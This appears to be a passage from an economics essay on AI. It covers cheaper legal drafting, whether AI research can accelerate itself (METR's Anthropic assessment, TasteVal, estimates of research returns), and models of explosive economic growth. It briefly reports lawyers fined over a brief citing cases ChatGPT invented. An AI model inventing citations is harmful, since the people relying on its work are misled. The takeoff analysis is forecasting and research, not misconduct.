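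Greater access has not led to many more victories. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-written and 53.6% of the others, although the flagged ones cited more law. Shah and Levy found that self-represented litigants still win clear victories in less than 1% of cases. Yet the number of settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, because there were more cases and a slightly larger share of them settled. Some of the new plaintiffs must therefore have received something, though the records do not include the amounts.

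### When both sides can file more

In most markets, buyers decide for themselves how much to buy, but demand for legal drafting also depends on opponents. Someone who is sued has to respond or risk losing by default, so one side's cheaper filings create work for the other.

Economists model this kind of dispute as a contest. Suppose a case is worth $100,000 to each side, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. Each side does best by spending a quarter of that, $25,000. At $500 a page, each files 50 pages. If AI cuts the cost to $50 a page, each files 500. Spending and the odds stay the same, but the judge has 1,000 pages to read instead of 100.

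In this model, the price elasticity of demand for pages is exactly 1, and nobody gains. Neither side can opt out, because if only one had the cheaper tool, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 91%. Real courts limit the length of filings, and judges do not decide cases by volume, so demand should respond less to price than it does in the model. But each side also has to pay someone to read what the other sends, which could raise total spending.

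The rise in docket entries is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Entries per case rose by 38% in self-represented cases and by 23% in the rest, so either lawyers are also filing more against each other or courts are issuing more orders. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race, but they compare two kinds of case rather than two opponents in the same case. Each party could also be writing more simply because drafting is cheaper, regardless of what its opponent files.

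Government agencies could face the greatest burden, because many of the new cases are against federal bodies. Their opponents can now draft a complaint for almost nothing, while the agencies still need staff to answer it.

### Brakes that cheaper tokens do not release

Congress sets the number of federal judges, which has grown only modestly since 1990. According to Shah and Levy, interim guidance from 2024 bars these judges from using AI to draft opinions. By mid-2025 self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court than before AI tools spread. These cases are taking no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic, though The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* calls the increase in entries an "existential paperwork nightmare". If courts do slow down, litigants will pay less to draft a complaint but wait longer for an outcome.

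Licensing limits who can sell legal help. In most American states, only a qualified lawyer may give legal advice for a fee, and a company owned by non-lawyers may not practise law. An AI company can sell a drafting tool to lawyers or to people representing themselves, but it generally cannot take on clients or appear in court. Hadfield has argued for letting corporations practise law so that ordinary people can afford legal help. Her earlier paper, *The Price of Law* (Hadfield 2000), suggests that this would not be enough to make lawyers cheap, because much of what they charge comes from the complexity of legal reasoning and the rewards to specialised skill.

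Lawyers are also personally responsible for what they file. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Most federal district courts now make lawyers certify whether they used AI. Checking 30 citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, which costs $1,250 at $500 an hour. Lower token prices don't reduce that cost, though better models and software that looks up each case automatically can.

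Hourly billing is a different kind of brake, since clients and firms could agree to drop it. A firm that bills by the hour and cuts a 20-hour job to 12 must raise its rate by 67% to earn the same. Ambrogi (2026), in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*, reports that small and midsized firms that bill only by the hour outnumber those that charge only flat fees by nearly 5 to 1. Flat fees lost ground over the past year. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that large firms also still bill by the hour, though their spending on knowledge management has risen 37.2% since 2021.

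Law firms can keep the first savings from AI without changing how they bill. LawSites reports that firms collect only about 85.6% of the value of their associates' time, because clients refuse to pay for some of it or the firm writes it off. If AI takes over only those unpaid hours, the firm's costs fall and the client's bill stays the same.

### How little reaches AI sellers

Harvey, the best-known company selling AI to lawyers, has passed $400 million in annual revenue (Ambrogi 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). It has more than 3,000 customers (Stanciuc 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*), so the average customer pays roughly $130,000 a year. American clients spend roughly $400 billion a year on legal services. Harvey's revenue, including sales abroad, is about 0.1% of that. Rival products and general chatbots add to the total, but even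 ten companies of Harvey's size would take only about 1%.

Individuals will add little to spending on AI legal drafting. If everyone who went to federal court without a lawyer in 2025 had paid $20 a month for a chatbot for six months, AI companies would have received about $5 million in revenue, less than Harvey makes in a week. Including state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American lawsuits, could multiply that figure, but many people without lawyers there would choose a free chatbot.

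Legal spending will probably keep growing for the next few years, mainly because lawyers' rates are rising and businesses have more work for them. Investors who value Harvey at almost 40 times its revenue expect AI companies to capture much more of that spending. Competition between models makes that hard while AI companies sell only drafting, since the $4,000 of drafting in the invented contract costs a few dollars in tokens. An AI company could charge far more if regulators let it advise clients directly and insure them against its mistakes.

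## AI research: a service that lowers its own cost

Translating one page doesn't make the next page cheaper to translate, but AI research can lower its own cost. It produces better and cheaper AI, and AI companies now use their own models for much of the work. When this research gets cheaper, a company can do more of it, and the extra research lowers the price again. If this effect is strong enough, it could cause a takeoff even without new chips or customers.

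Suppose a lab's chips can run the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers, who write code, propose experiments and analyse results. After some months, these researchers find algorithms that need half as much computing for the same work. The same chips now run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, who look for the next improvement.

The 20,000 will find it sooner only if it is less than twice as hard to find. Labs have already used up some of the easiest gains by removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text they train it on.

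### The condition for acceleration

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles, where research input means all the research that people and machines have done so far. Over a period of steady growth,

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Each doubling of research input takes twice as much work as the one before, but 2^r times as many AI researchers are available to do it. In this example, the first doubling takes 12 months.

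| r | Efficiency gain per doubling of research input | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 |

If r stayed at 1.5, each doubling would take less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 41 months. That cannot happen, so r would have to fall or the lab would run into some other limit.

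Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper to run or train at a fixed level of performance, and finds a gain of 2.51-fold a year. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.36-fold a year, which makes r 1.07, so doubling the research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Lowering r by 6% would be enough to prevent acceleration. Other researchers' central estimates include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

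The rate of efficiency gains is the least certain number here. One of the four estimates, based on the price of open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, is 3.2-fold a year, which would make r about 1.4. Another comes from retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations. Excluding gains that depend on scale, it is only about 9% a year, which would make r about 0.1.

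Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the total gain from better algorithms at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which matches Tadepalli's pooled figure. Citing earlier studies, they conclude that progress would not accelerate by itself if the number of human researchers stayed constant. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research workforce.

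Tadepalli adds a second condition because some research tasks, the weak links, still need people, and more copies of a model do not help with them. To estimate how fast these tasks are disappearing, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. On his central figures, the return is 3.45, well above the 1 that the condition requires. This result assumes that research at the labs has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests.

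He then varied all inputs at random within their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of draws.

His estimate of r counts only staff as research input, although labs were also running many more experiments. If computing for experiments grew fourfold a year and mattered as much as staff, total research input grew about 3.1-fold a year, and the return on it was 0.82. Doubling the thinking alone would raise total input by only 41%, so r for thinking alone would be half of 0.82, or 0.41, far below the threshold. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model omits computing for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

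### If experiments need chips

Researchers need chips to find out whether an idea for training models works. If chips and thinking are complements, cheap thinking soon stops helping, because researchers have more good ideas than they can test. The elasticity of substitution, s, determines how soon. In the next table, the number of chips stays fixed, and thinking and chips start with equal shares of research spending. The last column assumes that each input earns what it adds to the research.

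| s | Research output with 10 times the thinking | Research output with 1,000 times the thinking | Thinking's share of spending, at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | 97% |

At s = 0.5, no amount of thinking can more than double research output, and almost all the lab's spending goes to chips, which is an example of the Baumol effect. At s = 2, AI research can lower its own cost a great deal with the chips the lab already has.

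There are good arguments for both possibilities. A careful researcher can use fewer chips by choosing experiments well, running them on small models and predicting how the results will carry over to large ones. But some effects appear only at full scale, and studying them means paying for a large run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate s from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, the two are substitutes. They compared prices and quantities over 27 company-years and estimated s at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

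They then counted experiments instead of computing. Useful tests may have to be nearly as large as the newest models, and those models grew so fast that the cost of such a test rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. This gave an estimate for s of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments. In that case, they argue, AI research could explode only if it would also have exploded with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

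Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run constant, and they admit that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. The other estimate, 2.58, fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which means that thinking takes a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper.

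A later model goes further and assumes that algorithms improve only as companies invest in computing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that time horizons and computing both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits that assumption. But the assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so the fit does not independently test whether one could happen. Steady growth in both would also be likely if staff and computing had grown together.

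### What labs pay for

A lab's accounts can help show whether people or chips are the scarce input. A company that manages its research budget well shifts money until the last dollar spent on people adds as much as the last dollar spent on chips. How each input's share of the budget changes when prices change then shows whether the two are substitutes or complements.

In Whitfill and Wu's data, the wage share of research spending fell while computing got cheaper. On a simple reading, labs could replace some human effort with chips. But if labs were buying experiments, which had become more expensive, the same fall suggests that researchers and experiments are complements. On either reading, labs were still short of people. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, according to figures Tadepalli cites.

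Dividing spending between staff and chips is also becoming less informative, because AI agents that do research run on chips too. If a lab replaces $1 million of salaries with $100,000 of computing for AI agents, its accounts show money moving from staff to chips, although it has only replaced one source of thinking with a cheaper one. A useful breakdown would separate spending on people, chips that run these agents, and chips that run experiments. Whitfill and Wu's figures end in 2024, before AI did much research, and cannot separate the last two.

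Total spending on chips says even less about the loop, because it also covers training new models and serving customers.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent the eleven weeks to the end of October 2026 interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published version, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

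Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining results on many tests. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

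METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the speed-up is not explained by faster growth in the computing used for training. If that is right, it is hard to reconcile with a model in which algorithms improve only as fast as computing grows.

Part of the speed-up has other explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of progress had accelerated, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the change in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that progress in the public models alone could be read as one sudden jump, with the same rate before and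 after. The case for a lasting speed-up depends on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test.

For the pace of overall AI progress to double, research itself must speed up more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through both better algorithms and more training computing. If the two contributed equally before, and training computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

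Researchers also need computing for their experiments. If thinking and experiments matter equally and s is 1, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times as much thinking, so the range becomes four to nine. Cotra guesses the true figure is now around ten, because months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

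This calculation is relevant to the compute objection. At s = 0.5 with equal shares, even unlimited thinking could at most double the rate of discovery, less than the threefold rise in Cotra's example. Strong complementarity is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's estimate, unless Anthropic also began adding computing for experiments much faster than before.

Other figures from Anthropic support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026) calculates that this increase implies coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub is a reason for caution, since a large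 increase in code there led to few extra releases.

A doubling in speed does not establish that r is above 1. When a lab first adds a large AI workforce, research speeds up whatever r is. If r is below 1, the speedup then fades as ideas get harder to find, unless the lab keeps adding chips or the models take over more of the work. To tell the two cases apart, we would need a series of measurements, with computing held fixed, of whether each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. METR has data on only one change of pace, over one year, at a company that was buying more computing throughout.

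Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This would matter a great deal for the loop, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing which problems to work on.

### Getting more from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much research a model can get out of a fixed amount of experimental computing. It used eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Each run had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two of 24 recruited human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and their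 best attempt was the baseline.

A model scores 2 if it reaches the expert's result in half the chip time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the best models, the score has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Better judgment about experiments can therefore substitute for some extra chips, at least on tasks this small.

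AI labs don't publish their accounts, but the costs of these runs give a small-scale example. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. At $2.50 an hour, the chip cost at most $100 in either run, so its share of the total rose from about 1% with an expert to as much as 35% with Opus 5.5. Some of that rise comes from the study's design, because every participant had the same chip budget and could not buy more.

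Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking can save chip time. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for results. It used the chip 1.38 times as efficiently, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The extra thinking cost about $140 a run and saved at most $28 of chip time. On an experiment with 1,000 chips, the same proportional saving would be worth about $28,000. Nobody has shown that the proportion stays the same at that scale, but if it does, labs have a strong reason to spend more on AI thinking as their experiments grow.

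The study is an uncertain guide to work at the labs for several reasons. Its tasks have a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. The models also did not have to choose a research problem. And although they now reach good answers much sooner, the quality of their final results, ignoring how much chip time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

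None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that did not already exist in the literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing either, so the result may reflect the limits of 40 hours on one chip more than a gap between people and AI. It still matters for the loop, because r could fall once most of the useful combinations of known methods have been tried.

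Jaffe and Sherburn applied their results to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which algorithmic progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effect at about 9%, counting only the gain from AI doing more research work per unit of computing. On TasteVal, the efficiency of experiments doubles every 4.6 points on the index, which adds as much as another 15% per point, depending on how much of the research budget goes to experiments. If AI ran the whole lab and the trend continued, progress would sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers.

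The conclusion changes if people still do part of the work. If a third of research spending goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, it fails across the whole range.

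## What AI's share of spending means for growth and takeoff

If AI research keeps lowering its own cost, AI services could become very capable and very cheap. How much faster the economy would grow depends on what share of spending goes to AI services, and on whether that share rises or falls as they get cheaper.

### Share times productivity growth

An industry's contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its productivity growth. For an industry that sells mainly to other companies, the right share is its total sales divided by GDP. In 1910, farming made up 17.4% of US GDP, so a 10% rise in farm productivity would have raised GDP by about 1.7%. By 2018, farming's share was 0.8%, and the same rise would have added less than 0.1%.

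The rule holds only for small changes, because AI's share of spending changes as its price falls. Suppose AI takes 1% of all spending and its price halves every year, while other prices stay the same. A price that halves every year falls at a continuous rate of 69% a year, so AI at first adds 1% of 69%, or about 0.7 percentage points, to yearly growth. After that, AI's contribution depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else.

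| Elasticity of substitution | AI's share of spending after 10 years | Yearly growth from AI at that point | Total gain in income after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 17% | 126-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, each halving of the price cuts AI's share by about 29%. AI raises incomes by 0.6% in the first year, 0.4% in the second and 0.3% in the third, and the total gain never passes about 2%, however cheap AI becomes. Half of that 2% comes from having unlimited AI services, and half from moving the people and machines that used to produce them into other work.

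At an elasticity of 1, AI's share stays at 1% and AI adds 0.7% a year indefinitely. At 1.5, AI takes half of all spending after 13 years and growth keeps rising. The 126-fold gain is not a forecast, because AI needs chips, electricity and land, which would become expensive long before AI took nine tenths of spending.

In the first year nobody could tell these economies apart by AI's share. After two years the shares would be 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

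### Growth limited by what machines cannot do

Economists who expect modest growth from AI think the elasticity is well below 1. Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* treats GDP as the output of many complementary tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The share of spending on the machines' tasks rises when machines take over another task. It falls as machines become more plentiful and their output gets cheaper, which is the Baumol effect.

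In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until people do almost none. Growth nevertheless settles at a steady rate. The machines' share of income rises from zero to about a third and stays there. Workers still earn about two thirds of GDP because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive, while everything else has become cheap.

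The outcome changes if machines can do every task. If they do everything needed to produce goods and also keep improving, growth speeds up without limit. If they do everything needed to produce new ideas, income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy can reach infinite income, but the result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. With an elasticity below 1, growth does not explode while any fixed fraction of tasks still needs people.

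Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, a company gives each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper, so the two are perfect substitutes within a task. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 because it should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, which published estimates put at about 0.3 to 0.7.

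To estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past, they also asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several American industries and judge how much of each one machines did in past years, a step they call "heroic". By their figures, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On any given task, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

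The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the rate given in those answers, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The model also gives the gain from doing some tasks infinitely well while the rest of the economy stays as it is. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and σ is the elasticity between tasks, then

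GDP after / GDP before = (1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from perfect software (2% of GDP) | Gain from perfect cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 3.4-fold |

The 19% gain from unlimited cognitive labour seems small partly because the formula leaves displaced workers idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and be as productive as the resources already there, the gain at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 would be about 78%. Workers can't all switch occupations quickly, as accountants becoming electricians would have to, so the true figure is probably between 19% and 78%.

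### How fast machines take over the remaining tasks

Jones and Tonetti then project growth twice, first assuming that machines everywhere keep improving at the historical pace of American business, and then assuming that they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In both projections, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation.

| | Pace of private business | Pace of the computer industry |
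|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines relative to people | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Projected growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback (above 1, growth explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

At the historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth never sped up. At the computer industry's pace, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

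The historical projection is very close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti use the takeover rate, people's own improvement and current growth to approximate the strength of the feedback. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5, with the other inputs unchanged, gives a strength of 1.3. This changes the long-run forecast from non-explosive to explosive growth, though growth could still take decades to become fast.

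Critics mostly dispute how fast AI will take over tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, cites 13% growth in 2040 for the fast scenario, apparently from a different version of the paper. The blogger expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wider disagreement to how much weight economists give to bottlenecks.

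In the model, when capital's share of income is steady, growth in income per person equals people's own productivity growth plus the takeover rate divided by (1−σ). At σ = 0.3 and 0.5% productivity growth, 30% growth would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human work every year, five times the rate in the fast scenario, and investment in machines would have to keep up. Tadepalli's estimate for AI research is far higher, at about 60% of the remaining work every 131 days, but it covers a single occupation that mostly happens on a computer. Whether machines could take over work across the economy that quickly depends on how much of it resembles AI research and how much resembles wiring a house or calming a patient with dementia at night.

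### If computing power can do all the essential work

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, assume that AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year, and estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Their main argument concerns returns to scale. Today, a country can build more factories but not more workers. If AI can do the workers' jobs, an economy can invest in every input it needs. Suppose that, with technology fixed, doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2^β. More inputs also allow more research, which improves technology and raises output further. Estimates for the United States imply that doubling research input eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32. If β + 0.32 is above 1, each doubling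 of inputs eventually more than doubles output, the extra output pays for still more inputs, and growth accelerates. β therefore only has to be above 0.68, which allows for a good deal of scarcity in land and other things that people cannot produce.

Their second argument is that if AI workers are cheap enough, the economy could grow explosively by building a great many of them, without better technology. They estimate that computing hardware able to match a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saves at least 20% of its income, as many countries do, could grow by more than 30% a year. If the hardware cost $30,000, the required saving rate would rise to 32% by the same formula. The $15,000 estimate assumes that software can use a chip as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons.

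They also point out that even a one-off rise in output makes growth explosive for a while if it happens quickly. Automating most work over a century would barely change yearly growth, but doing so in ten years could raise it above 30%.

They take the objections seriously, especially those about regulation and inputs that are slow to expand, such as energy. But they argue that many of the others are made without specifying how much growth the supposed limit would still permit. A bottleneck that caps output at ten times today's level would still allow several years of explosive growth.

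Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long run of such an economy. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power, or compute, can eventually do any work that people do, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which growth depends on, and supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary.

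Compute is eventually used for every bottleneck task. If only people did an essential task, its price would keep rising as the rest of the economy expanded, until it became profitable to use compute for it. Once compute is used for every such task, people and compute add to output separately, and output grows at the same rate as compute. A worker earns at most the value of the compute needed to replace them. If labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, total wages end up higher than before, but their share of GDP falls towards zero.

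Restrepo's economy still has no singularity, because output can grow explosively only if the supply of compute does. If AI also does the science, better technology adds to growth. With Erdil and Besiroglu's value of 0.32 for the returns to research, 30% annual growth in compute would raise output by about 40% a year.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI computing in 2025 equalled 10.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, about three times as many as in 2024. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a brain performs roughly as many operations a second as one H100. By this rough calculation, the chips match about 6% of the US labour force in raw computing, and would match all of it by 2028 if they kept tripling every year. Restrepo cites estimates of the brain's computing power that run up to a thousand times higher, and the highest would delay that date by about six years. Matching workers in raw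 computing also falls well short of being able to do their work.

Restrepo and Jones agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. In both models, growth can be very fast once machines do everything essential, but until then the last tasks that need people hold it back. Jones and Tonetti doubt that those tasks will be automated soon, whereas Restrepo studies what happens after they are.

### New goods and measured GDP

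Even if AI made production explode, official statistics might show much slower growth. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) attributes this to how statisticians calculate real GDP. Real GDP growth averages the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by current spending, and new goods can attract most of the spending.

Suppose each decade brings a new generation of goods. Output of any good grows by 3% a year in its first decade, 30% a year in its second and 300% a year in its third. Buyers always spend 96% of their money on the newest goods, 3.9% on the generation before and 0.1% on the oldest. Real GDP then grows by about 4.4% a year in every decade, even though the growth rate of each existing good's output rises tenfold from one decade to the next.

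The arrival of a new good adds little to the index either, because there is no earlier price to compare it with. Korinek and McKelvey cite economist Jerry Hausman's finding that US statisticians overstated the yearly rise in telecoms prices by about 2.3 percentage points because they were slow to include mobile phones.

The effect of new goods on growth depends on how easily AI can produce them. If AI can produce them as easily as the old ones, spending shifts to goods whose output is growing fast, and measured growth rises sharply. If they depend on human time or attention, spending shifts to goods whose output grows slowly. Economists cannot tell from theory alone which kind people will invent. Many of the new uses of computing involved software, whose price fell far more slowly than the price of a calculation.

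This weakens both Turner's argument that powerful technologies vanish from GDP and the forecasts of explosive GDP growth. A low figure could mean that AI changed little, or that it changed so much that people now spend money on things nobody could buy before.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus argued that rapid progress in computing can cause runaway growth only if information can readily replace other inputs. He proposed checking the data for signs of this. Buyers should already be spending a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. Capital's share of income should be rising, information technology should be making up more of the capital stock, and capital should be growing faster than output. Productivity and wages should be growing ever faster.

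Most of his tests came out negative. The main exceptions were capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock, which were both rising. Even on those trends, he estimated that the threshold was roughly a century away.

Newer figures are available for only some of the tests, and they are still mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, so that test has become more positive. But the share of income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has multiplied enormously. That fits an elasticity below 1. The computer figures cover information-processing equipment, so they leave out most spending on software, and they end before the large AI investments of 2025 and 2026.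 Business spending on data centres, computers and software is now at a record share of GDP, which is evidence against an elasticity below 1.

Productivity had barely changed when Korinek and McKelvey wrote in May 2026. The tests also extrapolate from a period in which machines could do only some kinds of work, a weakness that matters more for AI than it did for computers. In the weak-link models, growth changes little until machines can do nearly all kinds of work. A negative result is therefore good evidence about the present, but much weaker evidence about what happens if the range of tasks machines can do widens quickly.

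### Estimates for AI itself

In 2026 economists began to estimate how readily AI replaces other inputs. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, counts AI chips as a separate kind of capital. It estimates that their quality-adjusted price fell 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. The American stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars.

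They then fitted a model of the economy to data on wages, income shares and returns to capital. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI capital and a combination of skilled workers and equipment. At that value, each halving of AI's price would cut spending on AI by about 7% relative to spending on those workers and equipment. In the model, halving the price permanently raises output by about 1%. Doubling how heavily companies rely on AI, without making it cheaper, lowers output by 1.9%, because companies then depend more on an input they have little of.

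An elasticity of 0.89 would limit gains much less than the 0.3 between Jones and Tonetti's tasks, though the two measure different things. In the example of an AI sector with 1% of spending, 0.89 would raise the ceiling on total gains from 2% to about 10%, and a value of 1 would remove it. A single aggregate estimate from such a short period probably isn't precise enough to rule out a value of 1. The AI series behind it also ends in 2024, before coding agents spread, and chips are only part of what a customer pays for in an AI service.

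*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, relates the elasticity to AI capital's share of income and the price of using that capital, both of which statisticians can track. When AI competes directly with labour, the paper's equation amounts to the earlier formula for AI's share of one market, with income in place of spending. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of AI, AI's income relative to labour's falls by 22% when the elasticity is 0.89 and more than triples when it is 1.5.

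Measuring the shares is difficult. When a company rents AI through the cloud, national accounts usually record the rent as a running cost and the capital as the cloud provider's. A few companies do most of the AI investment, so national averages may describe those companies more than their customers. Customers also need time to reorganise their work, so AI's share can stay low for years after its price falls. Bontadini and colleagues find that the fall in AI prices points to wide adoption in future, but their estimates of how companies switch between inputs better fit an economy of weak links that has not yet reorganised.

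Short-run estimates should therefore understate how far AI will replace labour in the long run. The size of the gap is unclear, because the slow reorganisation could itself be a lasting weak link.

### Value that has no price

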